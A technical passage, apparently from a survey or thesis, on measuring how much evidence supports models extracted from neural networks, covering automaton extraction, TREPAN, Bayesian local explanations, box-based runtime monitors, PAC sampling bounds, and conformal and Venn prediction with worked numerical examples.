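Verwer and Hammerschmidt tested their improvements on the 48 problems of PAutomaC, a 2012 competition in learning probability distributions over sequences. The score measures how far the learned probabilities are from the true ones, and lower is better. On one problem where the best possible score is 51.22, the original 1994 Alergia scored 82.92 and the improved version scored 51.24. Sinks account for only part of the improvement, since the new version also handles frequent states first and pools rare symbols differently. But Verwer and Hammerschmidt report that adding sinks improved the scores and the running time.

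They argue against using sinks for logs of a distributed file system. They learned an automaton from 4,855 normal sequences and raised an alarm whenever a sequence required a transition the automaton lacked or ended where no training sequence had. The automaton missed 1 of 16,838 abnormal sequences but raised false alarms on 4,132 of 553,366 normal ones.

Two of these false alarms show how the significance of an unseen event depends on the number of visits to a state. In the first, the sequence had reached a state with 1,257 visits in the training data, always followed by event 5, but continued with event 11. By the same reasoning as for the lower bounds, an event that never appeared in 1,257 visits has a probability of at most 0.24%, with 95% confidence. In the test data, 63 of the 139,761 sequences that began this way continued with event 11 (0.05%). Verwer and Hammerschmidt think the alarm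 was justified despite the label. In the second, the state had only 20 visits, always followed by event 9 or 11, and the next event was 26. After 20 visits, an unseen event can still have a probability of up to 14%, so the alarm is very weak evidence of an anomaly.

A threshold would have prevented the second alarm by removing the state, but the state is real. Several processes run in parallel, their events can come in almost any order, and an automaton needs a separate state for each combination of events so far, so some states are bound to be rare. Elsewhere, the same automaton has a path that only two training sequences used. It skips states that nearly all other sequences pass through, and Verwer and Hammerschmidt suspect that the program inferred it wrongly. Counts alone can't distinguish the rare but correct parts of an automaton from mistakes. Verwer and Hammerschmidt could do so here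 because they knew about the parallel processes. They could even work out that the missing transition should lead to a state with 634 visits, which the sequence would have reached if its last two events had come in the opposite order.

Gaps in the data need more careful interpretation when a network receives its inputs from outside. The 1,257 visits without an 11 are evidence about the software because it generated its own next event. If a network never received a 1 in C, the gap is evidence only about whoever supplied the inputs.

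### Comparing machines from different recordings

Counts are tied to a given set of state elements, and don't show whether another recording would have led to the same set. The obvious check is to extract several machines and see where they disagree. CrySSMEx is deterministic, so each extraction needs different data.

If new recordings are expensive, one can imitate them by repeatedly drawing 360 sequences at random, with replacement, from the existing 360 and extracting a machine from each sample. The one sequence that left C is missing from 37% of the samples, so the machines extracted from those samples would have no rule for C on 0, which clearly shows that the rule rests on little evidence.

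This method is less useful for the other defects, because agreement among the machines is only weak evidence of knowledge, although disagreement is good evidence of ignorance. Nearly every sample will contain about four times as many moves from A to A on a 1 as moves from A to C. If each machine keeps only the most common transition, they will all predict A and all be wrong one time in five. No sample gives a machine a rule for C on 1, so if the machines all fill that gap with the same default guess, they will agree on a transition that nobody has observed.

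The machines will also divide the internal states differently, so "A" in one may not match "A" in another, and it makes more sense to compare their outputs. Jacobsson considers measuring the average divergence between two machines' output probabilities, but sees no good general way to choose or weight the input sequences.

Jacobsson also proposes a method that avoids choosing a single average. Two systems run side by side on the same inputs and are treated as one system, which outputs 1 if their outputs differ and 0 if they are the same. CrySSMEx then extracts a machine from the combined system. This machine describes the situations in which the two systems disagree, and its size can serve as a measure of the distance between them. If they never disagree, the machine has a single state element, and the logarithm of the number of state elements is 0. Jacobsson had two neural networks in mind,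 but his extracted machines meet his own definition of an underlying system, so the method should work on two of them as well, though he did not test it.

### Uncertainty about a local explanation

Some extracted models imitate a system only near one input. LIME, a widely used example, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients indicate how much each feature contributed to the prediction. KernelSHAP does the same with weights from game theory. Neither method indicates how well the sampled copies determine the coefficients.

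Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, add this information with two Bayesian versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. They model the classifier's answer y for an altered copy z as

y = φᵀz + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

where φ contains the coefficients and π(z) is larger the closer z is to the original input. The error ε covers whatever the linear model can't reproduce, and has more room far from the original. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for φ, centered on the same coefficients that LIME would have found with the same copies and weights. From this distribution one can read a credible interval for each coefficient, a range that contains it with, say, 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold.

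Slack and colleagues separate the uncertainty about φ from the uncertainty about ε. As the number of copies grows, the first shrinks to zero, while the second settles at the error that the best linear model would still make. The first therefore corresponds to thin support, and the second to a wrong form of model. A linear explanation of a strongly curved classifier can have very narrow intervals around its coefficients and still fit badly, in which case the error term will be large.

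Their formula for how many more copies are needed makes the cost of precision explicit:

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/z)²) − S

S is the number of copies so far, s² their weighted squared error, π̄ their average closeness and W the precision the user wants. The value z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in their derivation it is the distance from the center to either end. With S = 200, s² = 0.1, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.1, the user needs another 107 copies. Halving W to 0.05 quadruples the total from 307 to about 1,230.

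One of their examples comes from COMPAS, a set of records on criminal defendants. LIME's explanation of a prediction with 100 copies contradicted its explanation of the same prediction with 2,000. The BayesLIME intervals for 100 copies overlapped, which showed that the ranking of the features was still uncertain. With 2,000 copies, they were narrow enough to identify "female" as the most important feature. In experiments on COMPAS, credit data and two image collections, Slack and colleagues found their explanations 53% more stable on average than those of LIME and SHAP. The central estimates are the same for the same copies, so the gain presumably comes from choosing better copies. Selecting copies where the explanation was least certain also made the process up to twice as fast. A study with 31 people supported the claim that the explanations identify the most influential features.

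All of this measures uncertainty about a local explanation. A narrow interval means that the copies determine the coefficients well around one input, but the classifier may still be wrong about that input, and the coefficients may not apply to another.

### Ignorance inside a rule

A rule based on hundreds of observations can still cover situations unlike any of them. Suppose a decision tree imitates a network that assesses loans, and one of its leaves approves every applicant with an income above $50,000. If the incomes observed for this leaf range from $50,000 to $90,000, an applicant with an income of $2 million gets the same answer, with the same observation count. The regions of an extracted machine have the same problem. CrySSMEx assigns each internal vector to the nearest of several averages, however far away that is, so every possible vector belongs to some state element.

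One remedy is to measure how far a new internal vector is from the data. Jacobsson suggests storing the average vector of each state element as its typical state, which would make the distance from that average easy to compute. But a fixed distance limit allows the same deviation in every neuron, and neurons differ a lot in the range of values they use. A limit wide enough for the most variable neuron is far too wide for the others.

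*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead uses boxes to warn when an image classifier receives an image of a class it never learned. The program runs the network on the training images of a class, keeps those that the network classifies correctly, and records the neuron values in one or more of the last layers. It clusters these vectors and stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron in each cluster. These ranges form the cluster's box. In a small example with two neurons, five vectors produce a box from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second.

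When the network later assigns an image to that class, the monitor accepts the answer only if the new vector lies in one of that class's boxes. A vector of (0.02, 0.30) passes, whereas (0.10, 0.30) triggers a warning.

To test the method, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections and then tested them on all the classes. For comparison, they also rejected images whenever the network's confidence was below 0.9 or 0.99. These thresholds worked poorly when the network was trained on few classes, because its confidence was often as high for images of new classes as for images of the classes it was trained on. The boxes detected many of the images of new classes, and each check took less than a millisecond.

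#### False alarms

The monitor never rejects a vector it was built from, but it can reject a new image of a familiar class. How often this happens depends on the amount of data. If n recorded values and one new value of a neuron come from the same source, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1. It falls outside the recorded range only if it is the lowest or the highest, which has a probability of 2/(n + 1). With d neurons, the probability that at least one value is out of range is at most 2d/(n + 1).

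For handwritten digits, with 40 neurons in the last hidden layer and about 6,000 images per class, this gives at most 1.3%. For traffic signs, with 84 neurons, the limit would be 17% with 1,000 images per class, and the actual classes had fewer. Clustering raises the limit further because it divides the images among several boxes. Henzinger and colleagues found that they had too little traffic sign data, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

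Enlarging the boxes reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through. With five known and five unknown digit classes, an enlargement factor of 0.09 was enough to remove all false alarms. This value was chosen using the test results, so a user would have to choose the factor on separate data and should expect a few false alarms to remain. Extending the boxes to cover the known classes' test images necessarily eliminated false alarms on those images, and often hardly reduced the number of unknown images detected.

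A box can also include a lot of empty space. If the recorded vectors lie along a diagonal, two of the box's corners contain no data, and a new vector there triggers no warning. Henzinger and colleagues tried octagons, which cut off such corners. Boxes in four layers detected more than octagons in one layer, with fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. The extra layers gave the boxes an advantage in this comparison, but the boxes were much faster despite having more layers to process. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also considers other shapes, but uses boxes partly because they require less computation.

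#### Boxes for an extracted model

For a decision tree, this kind of check needs almost no extra computation or storage. The tree can store the lowest and highest value of each input feature in each leaf and compare them with the inputs it already has when it makes a prediction. The applicant with $2 million would fall outside the stored range.

For an extracted machine, each box should enclose the vectors behind one rule rather than all the vectors in a state element, because the 400 vectors at which the network received a 0 in A may lie in a different part of the region from the 300 at which it received a 1. A rule with a single observation has a single point as its box, so practically every new vector triggers a warning. This agrees with the formula, which gives 2/(1 + 1) = 1.

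Checking the network's current internal vector against a box requires running the network to get that vector. This is fine if the machine runs next to the network to explain what the network is doing, but if the machine replaces the network, there is no vector to check.

The recording is a partial substitute, since it shows how the network reached each state element. The network entered C 200 times from B and 60 times from A, but left it only once. If it had arrived from B that time, the rule for C on 0 has one observation for sequences that come through B and none for those that come through A. The machine can keep these separate counts without the network, though each will be smaller than the total.

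## Asking the system again where the model is ignorant

If the underlying system is still available, someone can run it again in the situations where the extracted model is weakest. Jacobsson proposed an automated experimenter, which he called an Empirical Machine, that would extract a model, query it for its weakest transitions, drive the system into those situations, add the new observations to the recording, and extract again. He left it as future work. CrySSMEx stops when its machine fully describes the recording, and Jacobsson thought new data collection should begin at that point.

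He wrote his example queries in plain English because the query language did not exist yet. One is for an input sequence that would visit all state elements nearly equally often. Another is for the sequence that would most increase the machine's certainty about the system. A third is for the shortest sequence that would reduce the total probability to zero in a machine that starts with equal probability on every state element, leaving it unable to predict anything.

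In the A, B, C machine, the most obvious target is the dead transition at C on 1. Two 0s take the network from A to B and then to C, and a 1 then tests the transition. The program has to check the network's internal vector on the way to confirm that it is in region C. The program can't plan beyond that 1, because the machine has no rule for what comes next.

Repeating this experiment a hundred times would give the same result each time if the network is deterministic and always starts from the same internal vector. The program could instead reach C by another route, such as 0, 1, 0, 0. Jacobsson points out that an experimenter can copy and restore the state of a simulated system, which allows a better method. The recording contains 260 arrivals in C, each with its internal vector. The program can load these vectors into the network one at a time and feed it a 1 after each. This gives up to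 260 different observations of the missing transition, all from internal states that occur in normal use.

Jacobsson considered several strategies for collecting data. One was to equalize the visits to state elements. This would help C, where only one recorded transition starts, compared with 700 for A and 299 for B, but it would not guarantee that a 1 ever follows a visit to C. The program could also force the system through dead transitions, or look for the inputs on which the machine is most likely to fail. He recommended keeping the old recording as part of the new one, so that the program doesn't get stuck in a loop.

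He expected the models to grow quickly, because filling a gap usually creates more gaps. If a 1 takes the network from C to a region that needs its own state element, the machine gains two new pairs with no data, or 30 if the vocabulary has 30 words.

### Growing a tree from invented inputs

TREPAN, the tree extractor that Craven and Shavlik published a decade before Jacobsson's thesis, collects more data where its model has too little. It works on networks that classify one input at a time, so it can query them without first bringing them to a particular internal state.

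Ordinary tree-growing programs run short of data because each split divides the examples. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets has 303 heart patients. With nine tenths of them used for training, a node four splits below the root has only 17 patients on average. TREPAN adds to the real examples at a node by generating random inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path from the root, drawing each feature's value from that feature's distribution in the training data. The network then labels these inputs. In the experiments, TREPAN had at least 1,000 labelled inputs, real or generated, before it chose a split.

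It decides which node n to expand next with a simple score:

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

TREPAN scores each node by reach × (1 − fidelity) and expands the highest-scoring node first. Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. A node that receives 5% of inputs with a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands it before a node that receives 40% with a fidelity of 0.95, which scores 0.02.

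TREPAN uses a statistical test to decide when a node can remain a leaf. It calculates what proportion of the node's inputs belong to the most common class, and keeps querying the network until the probability that the true proportion is below 1 − e is less than d. Craven and Shavlik set both e and d to 0.05. By the exact binomial calculation, a node passes with 59 inputs that all have the same label, or 93 with one exception. But if a program repeats the test after every batch and stops at the first pass, the risk of accepting an impure leaf is higher than 5%.

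The tree also stops growing when it has 15 internal nodes, so some leaves may never pass the test. Their measured purity would be worth storing as a confidence estimate.

| Data set | Fidelity of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of TREPAN's tree | Accuracy of a tree fitted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
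| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

All these figures come from real examples that Craven and Shavlik held back from training. Unlike Eshbaugh's linear imitation, TREPAN's trees outperformed the directly fitted models on all four data sets, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. This is probably because the network could label as many inputs as TREPAN needed. The promoter tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network it was built to imitate.

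TREPAN draws each feature of its invented inputs separately, so it ignores relations between features. For a network that assesses loans, it might invent a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of work experience. The network will label this applicant like any other, and the tree may waste one of its 15 splits on impossible applicants.

### Queries and counterexamples

Recurrent networks are harder to query thoroughly because their inputs can be any length. L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, learns a finite automaton from two kinds of query. A *membership query* tests whether the system accepts a particular string. An *equivalence query* checks whether a proposed automaton is correct, and returns a counterexample if it isn't.

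Suppose a network accepts strings of a's whose length is a multiple of three. It accepts the empty string and rejects "a", so L* creates a state for each. The network also rejects "aa", so L* provisionally gives it the same state as "a". The resulting automaton accepts only the empty string. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "aaa", which the network accepts. This separates "aa" from "a", because only "aa" becomes an accepted string when one more a is added. L* gives "aa" its own state and proposes the correct automaton, a cycle of three states.

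An automaton built this way has no dead transitions, because L* queries the system about every input in every state before it proposes an automaton. But L* can still merge states wrongly because, like CrySSMEx, it treats two states as the same until it has evidence that they differ. It depends on counterexamples for that evidence.

A network can answer membership queries but not equivalence queries. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, get around this by dividing the network's internal states into regions and building a second automaton from them, to compare with the one L* produces. They then search for strings on which the two automata disagree. At least one automaton must be wrong about such a string, and running the network on it shows which. If L*'s automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample.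 Otherwise, a region combines internal states that behave differently, so the program splits that region and resumes the search.

The second automaton starts with a single region. The first split can produce up to 1,024 regions, so that the search is less likely to end too soon with a tiny automaton. Each later split adds only one region.

Weiss and colleagues compared this search with random sampling on two networks that had learned to recognize balanced parentheses among the letters a to z. The training data were about 44,600 strings with up to 11 levels of nesting. After at most 400 seconds of extraction with the new search, the automata agreed with both networks on 99.98% of these strings and handled eight levels of nesting. With random sampling, the automata agreed with one network on 87.12% of the strings and with the other on 94.19%, and handled only two and three levels.

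Random sampling did badly because nested strings are rare. With 28 symbols, "((()))" is one of about 480 million possible strings of length six. For the first network, sampling found two counterexamples, and the second took 32.6 seconds. The search found ten, each in 11 seconds or less. One of the ten was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, although it had classified all its training strings correctly.

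The method works less well on networks with messy behavior. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognize simple email addresses, and it made no errors on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The search soon found that the network wrongly accepted "25.net". L* then built automata to match all the network's odd behavior. The last one it proposed before time ran out had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings.

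The search can also end too early, because the two automata may agree with each other while both differ from the network. In 54 extractions from networks trained on small random languages, the search recovered exactly the intended language 36 times, but once it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

### Sampling in place of an exact check

Angluin also described a substitute for the equivalence query that comes with a guarantee. It runs the system and the proposed automaton on random inputs and accepts the automaton if their outputs always match.

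The necessary number of tests follows from a short calculation. If the automaton disagrees with the system on more than a share e of inputs, it passes m independent tests with a probability below (1 − e)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−em). L* may propose many automata, and each one is another chance to accept a bad automaton by luck. Angluin therefore allows a risk of d/2 in the first round, d/4 in the second, and d/2ⁱ in round i. These risks add up to no more than d, however many rounds there are. Setting exp(−em) equal to d/2ⁱ gives

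m = (1/e)(ln(1/d) + i ln 2)

For e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the first round needs 369 tests. Each further round needs about 69 more than the one before, so the tenth needs 993.

If an automaton passes, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees with the system on at most 1% of inputs from the source that supplied the tests. This is a probably approximately correct result, where "probably" refers to d and "approximately" to e. It doesn't identify any inputs on which the two disagree, and it guarantees nothing about inputs from another source.

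In the parentheses example, an automaton that handles only one level of nesting has a 92% chance of passing all 369 tests on random ten-symbol strings, because only about one string in 4,500 is balanced with two or more levels. The guarantee would be correct, since the automaton is wrong on far less than 1% of these random strings. But it would be useless to someone who works with deeply nested strings, because the automaton gets nearly all of them wrong.

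#### When the automaton fails the test

*Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks* (Mayr and Yovine, 2018) applied this kind of guarantee to automata extracted from neural networks. Some networks behave in ways that no finite automaton can reproduce, so L* might never stop. The paper's version, Bounded-L*, stops when the automaton reaches a maximum size, even if it still fails the test.

Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, provide an error bound for such an automaton. If it disagreed with the network on k of the m tests, the bound for that round is

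(m·e + ln(m choose k)) / (m − k)

and they use the largest value over all possible rounds. With the settings above, the largest value comes from the first round. One disagreement gives a bound of 2.6% and five give 7.8%. This is quite cautious, since Clopper and Pearson's method gives about 1.5% and 3% for the same counts and the same risk.

Mayr and colleagues also use L* to learn an automaton for just the strings on which the network violates some requirement, rather than a model of the whole network. If this automaton accepts no strings, violations have a probability of at most e, with confidence 1 − d. If the program finds a string on which the network violates the requirement, the violation is certain. They compare two networks in the same way. One could also compare a network with its extracted model to describe where the model fails.

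#### Automata that output probabilities

Many networks output a probability for each possible next symbol, so an error bound has to apply to probabilities. In *PDFA Distillation with Error Bound Guarantees*, Baumgartner and Verwer (2024) query such a network and build a tree with a separate state for each string. Their program merges two states only if the probability of every string in the tree stays within a chosen distance μ of the probability the network gives it. When the program finds a counterexample, it undoes all merges, adds the counterexample to the tree and merges again.

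Baumgartner and Verwer prove that the bound extends to all strings if the network is equivalent to a finite probabilistic automaton and the equivalence query is exact. In practice, the program tests a limited number of random strings of varying length, so the bound is guaranteed only for strings in the tree. If the automaton reaches its maximum size, the bound is not guaranteed even for those strings, because the program then merges each leftover state with its closest match, however poor.

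An absolute bound is also weak for long strings, whose probabilities are tiny. A string of ten symbols, each with a probability of 0.4, has a probability of about 0.0001. With μ = 0.001, an automaton that gives this string a probability of zero is within the bound. Baumgartner and Verwer also used much smaller values of μ, down to 10⁻¹⁰.

### Exploration and data from use

Free exploration finds many situations that never arise when the system does its ordinary job. Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke studied this problem in 2003. They trained 100 small networks on each of three prediction tasks until the networks made no avoidable errors. They then compared two ways of exploring a network's internal states: the exhaustive grid search of Giles and colleagues, and recording the network on strings from its own task.

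The search wasted the most effort on the language made up of "ba", "dii" and "guuu". Usually only one letter can come next in this language, but the search tries all six. Of the 46,656 possible strings of six letters, just 15 can begin a text.

The extra regions also made the extracted machines unstable. In a two-symbol task where every third bit depends on the two before it, 84% of the networks seemed to yield equivalent machines once the grid was fine enough. For the six-letter language, only 2% did, and the other machines kept changing as the grid became finer, even though the networks predicted the language perfectly. Jacobsson and Ziemke concluded that recording a network as it runs is the better method for prediction tasks with many possible inputs.

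Jacobsson acknowledges that the Empirical Machine is less suitable for systems whose inputs are tightly constrained. A network trained on strings of a's followed by equally many b's also reacts to any other string, so a program that experiments freely would build a large machine that mostly describes irrelevant reactions.

But data from ordinary use miss rare cases. For example, 2,000 test strings did not reveal that the email network accepts "25.net". This hardly matters if the network only receives strings like those in the test, but it matters a great deal if strangers can type whatever they like. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on the inputs the extracted model will have to handle.

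### Choosing which gaps to fill

An adapted version of TREPAN's score can rank the gaps in a state machine. The score for each pair of state element and input is the share of steps that will use the pair multiplied by its possible error, which is 1 minus the 95% lower bound on its rule's accuracy. The table gives the scores for the A, B, C machine with two input sources. The first produced the recorded data. The second sends long sequences in which 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the calculation assumes that the network goes from C to A on either input.

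| Pair | Possible error | Share of steps, recorded source | Score | Share of steps, random source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on 0 | 0.007 | 0.400 | 0.003 | 0.270 | 0.002 |
| A on 1 | 0.24 | 0.300 | 0.072 | 0.270 | 0.065 |
| B on 0 | 0.015 | 0.200 | 0.003 | 0.135 | 0.002 |
| B on 1 | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.003 | 0.135 | 0.004 |
| C on 0 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| C on 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

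With the recorded source, the gaps at C are not worth filling, and the transition from A on 1 accounts for almost the entire score. More observations could raise the lower bound there only from 0.76 to about 0.80, so the program should try to split region A instead. With random inputs, the two transitions from C become the most urgent, and experiments can improve both. The program should recalculate the scores after the first few experiments, because the share of steps at C depends on where the network goes from there, which the experiments will reveal.

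If nobody knows what inputs to expect, exploring just one step away from ordinary use is a reasonable compromise. The program restores an internal vector from the recording, feeds the network an input that never followed it, and then continues with ordinary inputs. This would fill the gap at C on 1 without sending the network through long sequences that will never occur. Knowledge of the task can narrow the choice of inputs further. In the six-letter language, for instance, the program need not test what happens when a "b" follows a "g".

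Jacobsson also suggests that the user's questions could guide the search. The program would keep refining its model without them, but when a question depends on a part of the model that has no data yet, the program would collect some. A model that abstains in such cases and passes the question to the underlying system could gather these data during normal use.

Search and sampling also complement each other. A search like that of Weiss and colleagues finds disagreements quickly but can't guarantee that none are left. Angluin's sampling test rarely finds unusual disagreements, but it puts an upper bound on how often disagreements occur. A program can therefore improve the model by search, then test it on fresh inputs from the intended source to decide whether to stop.

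Experiments can make a model worse if the program mixes their results with data from ordinary use. When the network is in A and reads a 1, it stays in A in 80% of the recorded cases. This percentage depends on the mix of internal states that ordinary sequences produce, so feeding the network many long runs of 1s would change the percentage. The rule would then rest on more observations but predict ordinary sequences less accurately. To prevent this, the program can keep separate counts for experiments and ordinary use, and rely on the experimental counts only where data from ordinary use are missing or very sparse.

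## Calibrating confidence against the underlying system

Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the predictions are right, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. The raw frequencies in an extracted model are usually miscalibrated because the extractor used the same data to choose the rules and to score them.

Suppose a decision tree imitates a network that answers yes or no, and in one part of the input space the two answers are equally likely whatever the values of the tree's features. The extractor looks for splits that isolate inputs with the same answer. Any five inputs from this region have a 1 in 16 chance of all getting the same answer, so if the extractor tries 20 separate groups of five, there is a 72% chance that at least one group does. The extractor then turns that group into a leaf with a record of 5 out of 5, but the leaf will agree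 with the network on only half of new inputs. Clopper and Pearson's 95% lower bound for 5 out of 5 is 0.55, which is still too high because it accounts for the small number of observations but not for the search.

Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl measured this effect on 25 data sets in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors* (2022). They trained a network on each, fitted a decision tree to the network's answers, and used the frequencies in the leaves as the tree's confidence that it agrees with the network. On new data, this confidence was on average six percentage points too high. In the worst case, a data set of 208 sonar signals, the tree's average confidence was about 91%, but it agreed with the network 72% of the time.

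*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that when a second model is trained to predict the first one's errors, nothing guarantees that its estimates match the actual errors. The confidence still needs to be checked on data that the extractor has not used.

### Agreement or truth

An extracted model's confidence can estimate how likely it is to match the network's prediction or how likely it is to be correct, and one number rarely fits both. On 306 breast cancer patient records, the uncalibrated tree of Johansson and colleagues agreed with the network 98% of the time but was right about only 71% of the patients. A confidence of 98% would therefore be accurate for predicting the network's output but far too high for predicting whether a patient will survive.

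Agreement between an imitation and its network can also stay about the same while the network's accuracy changes. In Eshbaugh's experiment on house prices, the linear imitation matched the network about as closely in the highest tenth of incomes as in the middle of the range. But the network's typical error rose from 0.52 in the middle to 0.93 in the highest tenth, where the imitation predicted prices better than the network did.

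Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, studied when a decision tree can replace a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many trees (1,500 in this case). They judged both models against the truth, counting an input as safe if the single tree's error exceeds the forest's by no more than a set tolerance. An input where the two disagree is therefore still safe if the single tree is closer to the truth. They add that the same method works when the standard is agreement with the forest.

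For someone who wants to predict the system, the right standard is whether the rules agree with it, and confidence is also easier to calibrate against this standard. Finding out whether a patient survives takes years, but calibrating for agreement requires only the network's labels for new inputs, which are available as soon as someone runs the network.

The calibration inputs still have to come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use. Invented inputs like TREPAN's would calibrate the tree for those inputs instead of real ones. The network's own training examples are also a poor choice, since it may have memorized some of them and behave differently on other inputs. Johansson and colleagues had only labeled data sets, so they trained a second network on two thirds of the training data and kept the other third for calibration. Anyone with a supply of unlabeled inputs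 can calibrate on those and use all the labeled data for training.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Here the "correct" answer is the network's. Suppose a tree imitates a network that approves loan applications, refuses them, or refers them to a human. The procedure has four steps:

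1. Collect 99 applications that the extractor has not used, and run the network on each.
2. Give each application a score, which is 1 minus the frequency of the network's answer in the tree's leaf. If the leaf has 70% approvals, 25% referrals and 5% refusals, and the network refers the application, the score is 0.75.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.80.
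4. For a new application, include every answer whose score would be at most 0.80, which means every answer with a frequency of at least 20% in the leaf. In the leaf above, the set is "approve or refer". In a leaf with 97% approvals, it is just "approve".

The new application also has a score, unknown until someone runs the network, which brings the total to 100. If the new application comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. In that case, the set contains the network's answer. Ties between scores, which are common in trees, can only raise this probability.

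With n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With a 90% target and fewer than nine cases, this rank is higher than n, so the set must include every answer.

The guarantee holds even if the tree is poor, but a poor tree produces larger sets. It requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that all 100 are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The guarantee in *Interpretable and specialized conformal predictors* depends on the same condition. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. Because successive steps of a recurrent network are not, it is safer for an extracted state machine to treat a whole sequence as one case and score it by its worst step. The sets will then contain the network's output at every step of a new sequence with 90% probability.

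#### What the 90% covers

The 90% rate is an average over all possible calibration samples. About 6% of samples of 99 cases give a rate below 85%. A cautious user could take the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which gives over 95% confidence that the rate for their sample is at least 90%.

Uddin and colleagues want this stronger kind of guarantee. They train a simple classifier to estimate how likely each input is to be safe, then look for the lowest cutoff above which few inputs are unsafe. They test each cutoff with the Clopper-Pearson method. For example, if all 300 calibration inputs above a cutoff are safe, the unsafe share is at most 0.76%, with 90% confidence.

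However, the proof of their guarantee seems to have a gap. They argue that they don't need to correct for repeated tests because they test the cutoffs in a fixed order, but this is true only if the search starts with the strictest cutoff and stops at the first failure. Their program starts with the lowest cutoff and continues until one passes, so each further cutoff is another chance to pass by luck. They report that violations stayed under control on 35 data sets, which is some reassurance but doesn't fix the proof.

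The 90% also does not apply to definite answers alone. If the network only answers yes or no, a set with both answers is never wrong, so all the errors fall on sets with one answer. If 40% of the sets contain both answers, 60% contain one, and 10% of all sets are wrong, a definite answer is wrong one time in six.

#### Conformal prediction for extracted rules

*Rule Extraction with Guaranteed Fidelity* (Johansson, König and colleagues, 2014) applies conformal prediction to rule extraction. The user chooses a maximum error rate, and the method keeps the rate of errors below it. Errors can be counted against either the underlying system's outputs or the truth. In tests on 27 data sets, all three setups kept to the chosen rate, and their predictions were "rather efficient", meaning the prediction sets were fairly small.

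Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues extended the approach to systems that output numbers in *Rule Extraction with Guarantees from Regression Models* (2022). In the usual form of conformal prediction for numbers, the score is the distance between the tree's output and the system's. If the 90th smallest of 99 distances is 3, the prediction for a new input is the tree's output plus or minus 3.

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) applies the idea to explanations that highlight parts of an image. The user sets a confidence level, and the method searches for explanations sufficient to reproduce the classifier's prediction at that level.

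### Venn prediction

Venn prediction, also from Vovk and colleagues, provides a range for the probability that the network will agree with a particular rule, a probability that a conformal set doesn't give.

Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022), in *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, use a simple version that treats each rule separately. They collect the held-out inputs that meet the rule's conditions and let the underlying system label them. If there are n such inputs and the system gives the rule's answer for k of them, the range is

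k/(n + 1) to (k + 1)/(n + 1)

The lower end of the range counts the new input as a disagreement, and the upper end counts it as an agreement. For 18 agreements out of 19, the range is 0.90 to 0.95. One of the two ends is a calibrated probability, but nobody knows which until the system has answered. The formula is the same as in the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1, but here the counts come from data the extractor has not used.

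Alkhatib and colleagues used these ranges to compare two sources of rules on 12 data sets. One was Anchors, a program that explains a single prediction by finding conditions that are enough to keep it the same. The other program recombined the conditions from Anchors into new rules. The recombined rules had narrower ranges and gave higher probabilities to the system's actual answers. But Anchors did better when every input without an applicable rule received a score of zero, so rules can look more certain simply because they cover fewer inputs.

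#### Pooling similar leaves

With few held-out inputs per rule, the ranges become wide. Venn-Abers prediction narrows them by pooling leaves, on the assumption that leaves with higher raw frequencies should also have higher calibrated probabilities. Suppose a tree has three leaves and 30 held-out inputs:

| Raw frequency of "yes" in the leaf | Held-out inputs | Network's answer was "yes" |
|---|---|---|
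| 20% | 10 | 3 |
| 60% | 10 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 6 |

The last two leaves are in the wrong order, since the one with the higher raw frequency got fewer yeses. Isotonic regression, which fits the best sequence that never decreases, therefore pools them into 13 out of 20. If a new input reaches the leaf with 100%, the program adds it once as a "no" and once as a "yes", and refits the sequence each time. The results are 13/21 and 14/21, or 0.62 and 0.67. Using that leaf alone would have given a wider range, from 0.55 to 0.64.

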